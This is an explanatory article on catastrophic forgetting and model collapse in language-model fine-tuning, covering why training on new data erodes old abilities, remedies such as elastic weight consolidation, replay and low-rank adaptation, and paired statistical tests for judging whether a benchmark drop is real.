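# Catastrophic forgetting and model collapse: why models lose capabilities during fine-tuning, and how to measure the loss

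## What does it mean to lose a capability during fine-tuning?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on new data causes it to lose much of its earlier performance. Model collapse happens when models get worse over successive rounds of training on data that earlier models produced. Both terms come up when a language model gets worse at something after further training, and people sometimes use them interchangeably, but they name different processes. The term "catastrophic forgetting" comes from connectionist psychology, which used small neural networks to model human learning and memory. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen for it. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023) described model collapse in generative models (models that produce text or images) trained on their own output.

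### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time. Training changes the weights in many small steps to shift the probabilities in a desired direction.

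The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as the first stage, in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad general information. Fine-tuning is any further training after that, on new data or for a new reward. Studies of forgetting use "base model" more loosely, to mean the model just before the training step under study. For instance, the base model in the main experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The looser usage suits these studies because they measure what a model lost in one particular training step.

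In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with example answers, which may come from people or from another model. Each training step raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. An example answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11.

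Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers instead of on example answers. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each a reward (in the simplest case, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect), and the training step makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. An answer that the model never samples gets no reward, so RL adjusts what the model already produces at least occasionally.

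Data are on-policy when they are sampled from the current model; "policy" is the RL term for the model's distribution over answers. RL data are on-policy because the model keeps producing new answers as it changes, but SFT data usually are not. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of SFT whose data are on-policy to different degrees. One version trains small models on answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Another trains each small model on correct answers that it wrote before training began. Those answers start out on-policy but become less so as the weights change. Sampling a new set at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data) keeps the data approximately on-policy.

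Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold what the model learned earlier. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss doesn't measure old abilities, so a step that improves the new answers can leave the old ones better, worse or unchanged. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run, and a claim about what fine-tuning did to a model strictly applies to only one checkpoint.

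### Measuring how far a model has moved

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take a prompt that has only two possible answers, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5; after fine-tuning, the model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. For each answer one takes the logarithm of the base probability divided by the tuned probability, multiplies it by the base probability, and adds the results:

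KL(base, tuned) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1, so both logarithms and the divergence would be 0. The only positive term in the sum comes from answer B, which the base model often gave and the tuned model seldom gives. If the tuned model never gave B, the divergence would be infinite.

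The order of the two models matters. Weighting by the tuned probabilities instead gives KL(tuned, base) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. KL(base, tuned) is large when the tuned model has dropped answers the base model used to give, while KL(tuned, base) is large when the tuned model gives answers the base model hardly ever gave. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(base, tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. Chen and colleagues use both orders, but mostly to compare the model in training with an ideal policy for the task, so the two papers' divergences are not directly comparable. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so researchers can't list every possible answer and instead estimate the divergence from samples.

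A large divergence can be an improvement, as when the probability of the correct answer rises from 50% to 90%. Whether a change on the new task comes with damage to old ones is an empirical question.

### Performance and capability

Suppose a developer has a model that answers 300 of the 500 questions on a mathematics test correctly. The developer fine-tunes it on legal questions and gives it the same test again, and now it answers 285 correctly. (The example is invented.)

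Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 57% after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues, who define forgetting as accuracy before training minus accuracy after it, averaged over tasks other than the one trained on, would record a drop of 3 percentage points. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses relative change, which here is −5%, on the boundary between "minor" and "moderate" on its scale. It reserves "catastrophic" for relative losses of more than 20%, which for this model would mean accuracy below 48%. Most of the literature uses "catastrophic forgetting" for a loss of any size.

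The developer has measured performance, which is the model's score on a particular test with a particular prompt, sampling method and scoring rule. A capability is what the model can do under some reasonable prompt, or after slight retraining. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that evaluators observe only performance and have to infer the capability from a range of results.

The distinction between competence and performance comes from cognitive science, where Noam Chomsky introduced it for language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as though they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. The same reasoning can also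 help show that an ability is missing. Researchers once thought that chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn syntax.

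Language models face many such obstacles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, the division of text into tokens, context length and constraints on the output. It gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but still assigns higher probability to the right completion. A high score can also overstate a model's ability. If the model in the earlier example had memorised some of the 500 answers during pre-training, part of its original score of 300 would not have reflected mathematical ability, and fine-tuning that erased those answers would lower the score without making the model worse at mathematics.

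Definitions differ on when a capability counts as lost. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance, over many similar questions and many prompts, stays clearly above a baseline. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition of "latent" is a little too narrow for studying forgetting, because it leaves out abilities that return after slight retraining. If a tuned model regains its 15 lost answers after a few dozen training examples on an unrelated subject, it can hardly have learned the mathematics from them, so most of the ability must still have been in the weights. But including slight retraining makes the boundary vaguer, because retraining on mathematics itself could teach the skill afresh, and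 someone has to decide how much retraining is slight.

Thede and colleagues instead widen forgetting to cover any systematic drift that makes a model worse to use. They sort their tests by what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. After they fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter model from the Qwen 3 family on legal data, it gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.7% on a test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who had looked only at the two familiar benchmarks would have reported no forgetting. However, the wide definition groups changes in habit with losses of ability. The same model's verbosity fell by 4.3%, for example, which may be what the user of a legal assistant wants.

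### Five explanations of one drop

At least five different accounts fit a fall from 300 to 285.

The capability may have been overwritten. If so, the training steps that improved the legal answers also changed weights the model needed for other skills, such as handling percentages, and the information needed to answer the 15 lost questions is gone. A different prompt will not bring the skill back, and the model has to be trained on it again. This is what most people mean by catastrophic forgetting.

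The capability may still be in the weights but not show in the model's answers. For example, fine-tuning on legal text might have left the model with a habit of giving short, confident answers, so that it stops writing out its working and gets long calculations wrong. It would get them right again if the prompt asked for the working. Researchers call this kind of loss spurious forgetting.

The drop may be temporary. If the developer had continued the same legal training, the score might have risen back to 300 without any mathematics examples. That would be transient forgetting, and a developer who tests only once, at the end of a short run, cannot distinguish it from a lasting loss.

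The training data may have narrowed the range of methods the model uses. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as making post-training less labour-intensive. A model's output tends to favour common phrasings and methods over rare ones. If another model wrote the legal answers, the tuned model may have come to rely on standard methods for every problem, and the 15 lost questions may be the ones that need an unusual method.

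The lower score may also be a measurement error, with the model no worse than before. When a model samples its answers, two runs of the same weights rarely give the same score, and a difference of 15 may be within that noise. The scoring program can also be at fault, for example if it looks for a number at the end of the answer and the tuned model now puts it at the beginning. This kind of scoring error resembles spurious forgetting, but reading the answers can distinguish them. In a scoring error, the model wrote the correct number and the program missed it. In spurious forgetting, the model wrote an incorrect number but still has the ability, and would have answered correctly with another prompt.

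More than one of these accounts can be true at once. Some concern where the ability is now, one concerns how long the loss lasts, and the one about generated data concerns what caused the change, so narrowing might turn out to be overwriting with a known cause. Different accounts may also explain different questions among the 15. Finding out which accounts apply matters because they call for different responses: mixing mathematics back into the training data, changing the prompt, training for longer, replacing the generated answers, or leaving the model alone and repairing the test.

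### The senses of "collapse"

Model collapse concerns a sequence of models. A developer trains a model, samples data from it, trains the next model on those data, and repeats. Each round is called a generation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that this process also includes repeatedly fine-tuning one pre-trained model on generated data, which makes model collapse relevant to fine-tuning.

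Researchers disagree about what has to go wrong over the generations to count as model collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. These include any rise in error on real data, error that grows without limit, variety that shrinks towards zero, the disappearance of the distribution's tail (its rare events), and the appearance of invented material that the real data never contained. The same result can therefore count as collapse under one definition but not another. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Another group took the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred, because the error had not grown without limit.

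A single model can also lose variety in one round of training, without successive generations of models. The shift from 50/50 to 90/10 is a mild case. It lowers the entropy of the answers, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, and could come from RL, SFT on human answers, or any other training that favours A. Writers call this loss mode collapse or diversity collapse. Model collapse is described in similar terms, since two of its eight definitions refer to shrinking variance and to vanishing modes (distinct clusters in the data), but a loss of variety in one model is not evidence of a recursive process.

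Engineers also use "collapse" for a training run that fails numerically. The loss shoots up instead of falling, the model starts to produce gibberish, and engineers usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller steps. When model collapse is defined as unlimited error, the error grows from one generation of models to the next rather than within a run, and every run may have gone smoothly.

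Xie and Hu distinguish catastrophic forgetting from model collapse by cause. Forgetting comes from interference between tasks that a model learns in sequence, while collapse comes from repeated training on generated data. They also say that forgetting occurs primarily in discriminative models, which sort inputs into classes, but this is hard to accept now that Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have both measured it in language models. The distinction by cause still holds, and both processes can occur in the same project. For example, if a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on legal answers that the model itself wrote, the change of subject may make it worse at mathematics, and the reuse of its own text may narrow the range of its legal arguments.

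## Why does learning new data damage old abilities?

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network uses overlapping sets of weights to produce different answers. A training step that improves one answer therefore changes others as well.

### The first demonstrations

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the sums that include a two. The network learned the twos, but it started getting the ones wrong almost as soon as the new training began, and soon lost them. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts this with an older experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the old pairs relatively gradually,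 whereas forgetting in the network was "anything but gradual".

Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 for networks that modelled recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has seen an item before. He trained the networks on items in sequence, and they rapidly forgot items they had learned well. Further training didn't reliably make them better at telling studied items from new ones.

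Researchers soon proposed remedies. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993) describes French's technique, which significantly reduced forgetting by keeping the network's internal representations of different items apart, and Hetherington's proposal to train the network beforehand on a large body of similar items. Language models get this kind of prior training on an enormous scale, but very long pre-training can make them more fragile.

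### How a step on new data changes the old loss

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data:

Δθ = −η g_new

Here θ stands for all the weights, Δθ for the change in them, g_new for the gradient of the new loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on the old data changes by approximately

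g_old · Δθ = −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, a model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of (1, 2) on the new data. If the gradient on the old data is (−3, 1), the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, and the old loss rises by about 0.01. If it is (3, 1), the dot product is 5, and the old loss falls by about 0.05. Training on new data can therefore improve old tasks, which researchers call backward transfer. The outcome depends on whether the two gradients point in similar directions.

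Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to single facts in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. In their simplified model, a layer of weights receives a key (a list of numbers that represents the subject of a fact) and turns it into an internal state, from which a later layer reads the answer. A training step on a new fact moves the internal state of each old fact in proportion to the dot product of the new and old keys. If the new key's dot product is 1 with itself and 0.3 with an old key, the old fact's state moves 30% as far as the new fact's. Keys with a dot product of 0 don't interfere, which explains why French's separation of representations helped. A shift that all old facts share can hide them without destroying them, and it can later reverse.

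After long training on the old data, the old gradient is close to zero, because otherwise further training would still be lowering the loss. The formula above then predicts almost no damage. What remains comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weights move:

change in old loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights. If the weights don't interact, the formula sums ½ × curvature × (distance moved)² over the weights.

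Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along the other. Changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same change to the second raises it by only 0.005. If an answer had a probability of 0.9, a rise of 0.5 in its loss lowers that probability to about 0.55, while a rise of 0.005 leaves it just under 0.9. Two fine-tuned models can therefore be equally far from the base model and have forgotten very different amounts.

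### Elastic weight consolidation

If the damage depends on the direction of the move, training can try to avoid the expensive directions. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), which they called elastic weight consolidation. One would like to minimise the new loss plus the damage to the old one, and the curvature formula supplies an estimate of the damage. But a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries. The method therefore keeps one number per weight and ignores interactions. For that number it uses the Fisher information F, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old answers, which approximates the curvature when the model fits the old data well. The training loss becomes

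L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Each weight behaves as though a spring tied it to its old value, and the springs are stiffest where the old loss is steepest.

In the two-weight example, suppose the new task only requires the sum of the weights to rise by 0.1. Ordinary training moves each weight by 0.05 and raises the old loss by about 0.126. The least damaging solution moves the steep weight by about 0.001 and the flat one by 0.099, which raises the old loss by only 0.005. With the penalty, training favours this solution. But if the new task requires the steep weight itself to move by 0.1, no such solution exists, and the developer must accept either the damage or a model that doesn't learn the task. The penalty also relies on an estimate made at the old weights, and this estimate becomes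 less accurate as the model moves away from them.

### Limited capacity

Whether a language model can learn new data without damaging old abilities may depend on how much of its storage capacity is already used. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2–4 bits of information per parameter (weight). They propose that a small model trained for long enough approaches this limit and can then store new information only by overwriting old information.

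They tested this on a model with 6 million parameters, which by those estimates can hold between 1.5 and 3 megabytes. One copy was pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 120 million tokens, and another on 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish text, with a penalty for changes to the model's earlier predictions. The briefly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could only gain Spanish by losing English. Adjusting the penalty only changed how much of one language it lost for the other.

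Marek and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to the same pre-training loss, and the larger ones forgot less during fine-tuning. Every model reached the target loss on Spanish with a weak penalty, but forgetting was severe. When the penalty was strong, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data.

Developers do train models this heavily. About 7–20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget, but some developers go as high as 60,000 because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. However, most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. The researchers also inferred spare capacity from model size and pre-training loss instead of measuring stored information, so heavily trained models might forget more for some reason other than a lack of spare capacity.

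### Long pre-training and fragile weights

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found evidence that longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pre-training went on, but after fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version with 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on tests of reasoning and question answering, and overall it performed about as well as a model with half as much pre-training. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter,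 compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had trained. Noise contains nothing for the model to learn, so this damage cannot come from new information competing for space. At first, the benefit of further pre-training outweighed the added damage, but beyond some point the noisy models got worse with more pre-training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

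Their mathematical analysis of a simplified linear network shows how this can happen. The network learns the strongest features of its data first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but noise can then disrupt that feature, which adds error proportional to σ. Suppose the added error is 0.2σ. Learning a feature of strength 1 then removes an error of 1 and adds 0.2, while learning a feature of strength 0.1 removes only 0.01 and adds 0.02. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn, and the network would withstand noise better without them.

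Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. In the two-weight example, each training step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by (1 − η × curvature), where η is the learning rate. With a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.02, this factor is −1, so the weight jumps back and forth without getting closer. With any higher curvature, it would move further away at each step. Training at 0.02 therefore keeps the model out of regions with a curvature much above 100. Lowering the rate to 0.002 raises the limit to 1,000, and at that curvature a later move of 0.1 would raise the loss by 5 instead of 0.5.

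Nobody has proved that language models, whose training is more complicated, follow this rule exactly. But Rofin and colleagues found signs of it in five models. They estimated sharpness (the steepest curvature) by measuring how much a little noise changed the models' predictions. In SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training, sharpness stayed flat and then shot up when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is correlational.

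The OLMo-1B results cannot separate the two explanations, because the later checkpoints had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. The small models trained by Springer and colleagues provide better evidence. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile, so whether the rate had fallen cannot fully explain the fragility. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the explanation that Rofin and colleagues prefer could still be partly right.

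### Learning rates during fine-tuning

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning helps preserve old abilities. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model.

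The route training takes matters even if both models end up with the same loss on the new data, because many settings of the weights give that loss and the learning rate influences which of them training finds. Rofin and colleagues examined individual steps and found that doubling a step's size roughly doubled the rotation of the model's representations but less than doubled the improvement on the new data. In an invented example, a small step lowers the new loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as large lowers it by 0.16 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes eight small steps and 8 degrees of rotation, or five large steps and 10 degrees. Starting from a sharper base model had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

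These results suggest that limited capacity is not the only cause of forgetting, since the models trained at different learning rates had the same number of weights and fitted the new data equally well. Marek and colleagues, who argue for the capacity limit, also found that optimisation matters. They pre-trained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English and then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models forgot least when the learning rate was high in pre-training and low in fine-tuning. The benefit of a high pre-training rate fits the sharpness explanation.

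Once the learning rate is fairly low, however, halving it doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result without further reducing forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes varying the rate during training. It derives an upper bound on the forgetting in each step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data. Its schedule therefore takes small steps while that loss is high and larger ones as it falls.

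Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't compromise performance on the new task, but they measured fit to the training examples, not performance on unseen ones. A developer would still have to test how low the rate can go before performance on unseen examples suffers.

### Replay

A network like McCloskey and Cohen's can learn the ones and the twos if it practises both together. Replay applies this to fine-tuning by mixing old data, or an imitation of it, into the new training. The loss becomes

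L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

and each step now follows both gradients. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 2) and (−3, 1), a step on the new data alone raised the old loss. Adding the old gradient with a weight of λ changes the dot product from −1 to −1 + 10λ, because the old gradient's product with itself is 10. At λ = 0.1 the damage disappears, and above that the old loss falls.

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model seldom have its pre-training data, but Marek and colleagues show that data generated by a language model can often replace it. They trained a 2-million-parameter model on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting digits, and finally on addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When they instead froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it, and mixed them into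 the training data, the model lost no accuracy on the earlier tasks.

The replay loss can take two forms. One treats the old text as ordinary training examples and raises the probability of each token in it. The other penalises the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the tuned model's at every token. If the predictions on some replayed text shift from 50/50 to 90/10, as in the earlier example, the divergence is 0.51. With λ = 10, the strength that Marek and colleagues used in some experiments, the penalty is 5.1, far more than the 0.59 that training gains by raising a new answer from 0.5 to 0.9. For small changes in the weights, the KL penalty is also approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, with F now the full table of Fisher information. Elastic weight consolidation can thus be seen as a cheaper approximation to it that ignores interactions between weights. (Researchers also use KL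 divergence to predict forgetting.)

Marek and colleagues tried both forms while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. Although its developers had trained it to answer users, it produced text that resembled pre-training data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage on the history of Cinderella and Python code. They also tried public data from a different model, OLMo 3. With either source, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Using the OLMo 3 text as ordinary training examples caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest that this was because the model had to learn yet another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only discourages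 changes in its predictions.

Replay also made high learning rates usable in the English and Spanish experiments, where the model reached its target much faster without the forgetting that fast training otherwise causes. In the comparison of model sizes, adding replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did, although larger models still forgot less. The heavily trained 6-million-parameter model lost its English despite a replay penalty, so replay cannot make up for a model's lack of capacity.

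The developer in the running example could sample text from the model before the legal training and penalise changes to its predictions on that text. How well this would protect the model's performance on the 15 mathematics questions presumably depends on how much of the text involves similar mathematics. If the samples are mostly about other subjects, such as clinical trials or fairy tales, the penalty may do little to preserve the model's ability to calculate percentages.

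### The dispute over low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's original weights, which are arranged in large tables called matrices, and learns a correction to each matrix. The correction is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. The width of the narrow matrix is the rank r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. Because LoRA allows fewer kinds of change than full fine-tuning, it might preserve more of the base model.

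*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems on a programming test, and the LoRA model at rank 256 solved 22.4%. On three unrelated tests of common sense and science, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. With a smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. LoRA had almost no advantage after training on mathematical web pages, where the two methods scored 61.6% and 61.3% on the unrelated tests and full fine-tuning learned more.

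Marek and colleagues report a case in which LoRA learned less and forgot more. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Biderman and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Their own, 205 million parameters |
| New data | 73 million to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics | 10 million tokens of mathematical text, used repeatedly |
| Learning rate | Tuned separately for each method | 0.00001 for every method |
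| Forgetting | Accuracy on three unrelated tests | Fit to the pre-training text |

The learning rate is probably the most important difference. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. Marek and colleagues used a rate well below this range, which would explain why LoRA learned less, but not why it forgot more, since low rates normally reduce forgetting. Perhaps LoRA trained for longer, because each run continued until performance on held-out mathematical text began to decline. The subject may matter too, as Biderman and colleagues found LoRA's smallest advantage in mathematics. The result shows that learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less, but not how a well-tuned LoRA would have done on the same model.

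*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both did equally well on the new task, so the difference wasn't merely due to learning less. But LoRA forgot more at high learning rates. It also did worse when the researchers trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on six tasks in a row and merged LoRA's corrections into the weights after each one. In *Least but not Last* (2026), which method forgot more depended on the dataset. The forgetting scores were 6.62 for LoRA and 5.30 for full fine-tuning on one dataset, but 0.43 and 2.69 on another.

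Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a specific change in the weights. A weight matrix can be broken down into separate directions, ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions, that barely resembled any of the old. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. In the sequence of six tasks, each task added its own intruders.

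In the curvature formula, LoRA limits how many directions the weights can move in but not how steep those directions are, and a single large move along a steep direction can do more damage than many small moves along flat ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) addresses this by adding a curvature penalty to LoRA, similar to the one in elastic weight consolidation. The penalty reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points compared with plain LoRA. Estimating the curvature from a broader sample of old data helped further. A stronger penalty protected more of the old abilities but made the model learn the new task less well or more slowly.

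## Is the drop real or a product of the measurement?

Before looking for the cause of a fall from 300 to 285, the developer needs to know whether the model got worse at all. Two totals cannot settle this, but a developer who has kept the individual answers can compare them question by question. Suppose the comparison gives these counts:

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning | Total |
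|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Wrong before | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Total | 285 | 215 | 500 |

The model lost 40 answers and gained 25, a net loss of 15 questions or 3 percentage points.

### Paired and unpaired tests

A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary if we repeated the test with another 500 questions of the same kind. For a score s on n questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 2.2 points for each of the two scores. If the two models had taken different tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points, which is more than the 3-point drop. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

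Both models answered the same questions, however, so the developer can work with the change on each question. It is −1 for 40 questions, +1 for 25 and 0 for the other 435. The variance of these numbers is 65/500 − 0.03², or about 0.129, and the standard error is √(0.129/500), or about 1.6 points. Pairing has halved it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain with the formula for the variance of a difference:

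Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both models tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. In the example, the formula gives 0.240 + 0.245 − 2 × 0.178 = 0.129. Unusually hard questions lower both scores but have much less effect on the difference between them.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 answers that changed. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

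z = (40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) ≈ 1.9

which is just short of 1.96. One can also calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. The chance of at least 40 losses among 65 changes is about 4%, and the chance of an imbalance this large in either direction is about 8%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which develops a test for whether an optimised version of a model is worse than the original, uses the first figure because it looks only for degradation. With a 5% threshold, the developer's verdict depends on which figure they use, so they have to choose before seeing the result. If they would also have reported an improvement, they should use the second.

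The 95% confidence interval runs from practically no loss to a loss of about 6 points. The test is simply too small to say more. Even if the true loss were exactly 3 points, a test with this standard error would detect it slightly less than half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ in 80% of cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance/δ²

For δ = 0.03 and a variance of 0.129, this comes to about 1,120 questions. Miller's example, with a slightly smaller variance, needs 969, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

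These formulas assume that the questions are independent. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, translates each of its 250 problems into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language is likely to fail it in others. When Miller took this into account, the standard error of a model's score rose by a factor of 1.9. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it rose by a factor of 3. If the developer's 500 questions were 100 problems in five versions each, the estimate of 1.6 points would probably be too low.

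Published reports often give only totals, so readers can't run a paired test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the example, this rule gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which corresponds to about 120 changed answers. Only 65 answers changed, so the rule would be too cautious here.

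A developer who runs many tests will also see some false alarms. With 20 tests and a 5% threshold, an average of one will show a significant change even if the model is the same. Holm's method corrects for this by first comparing the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) with 5% divided by the number of tests. For 20 tests that is 0.25%, and the p-value for the drop from 300 to 285 would be far above it.

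### The noise floor

A model that samples its answers can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. If it solves the question with probability p, the chance that it is right on the first of two independent runs and wrong on the second is p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p = 0.5.

Suppose the base model in the running example always solves 250 of the questions, never solves 150, and solves each of the remaining 100 half the time. It scores 300 on average. If the developer runs it twice without any training in between, they should expect it to "lose" 25 answers and "gain" 25. This apparent change is the noise floor, and the developer has to test the base model twice to measure it. Here it would account for all 25 gains after fine-tuning and 25 of the 40 losses.

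A total can hide much of this movement. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the same test twice. Of 18 flawed items in one group, the model rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second. It gave the same verdict both times on only 11, so four items must have gone from rejected to accepted and three from accepted to rejected.

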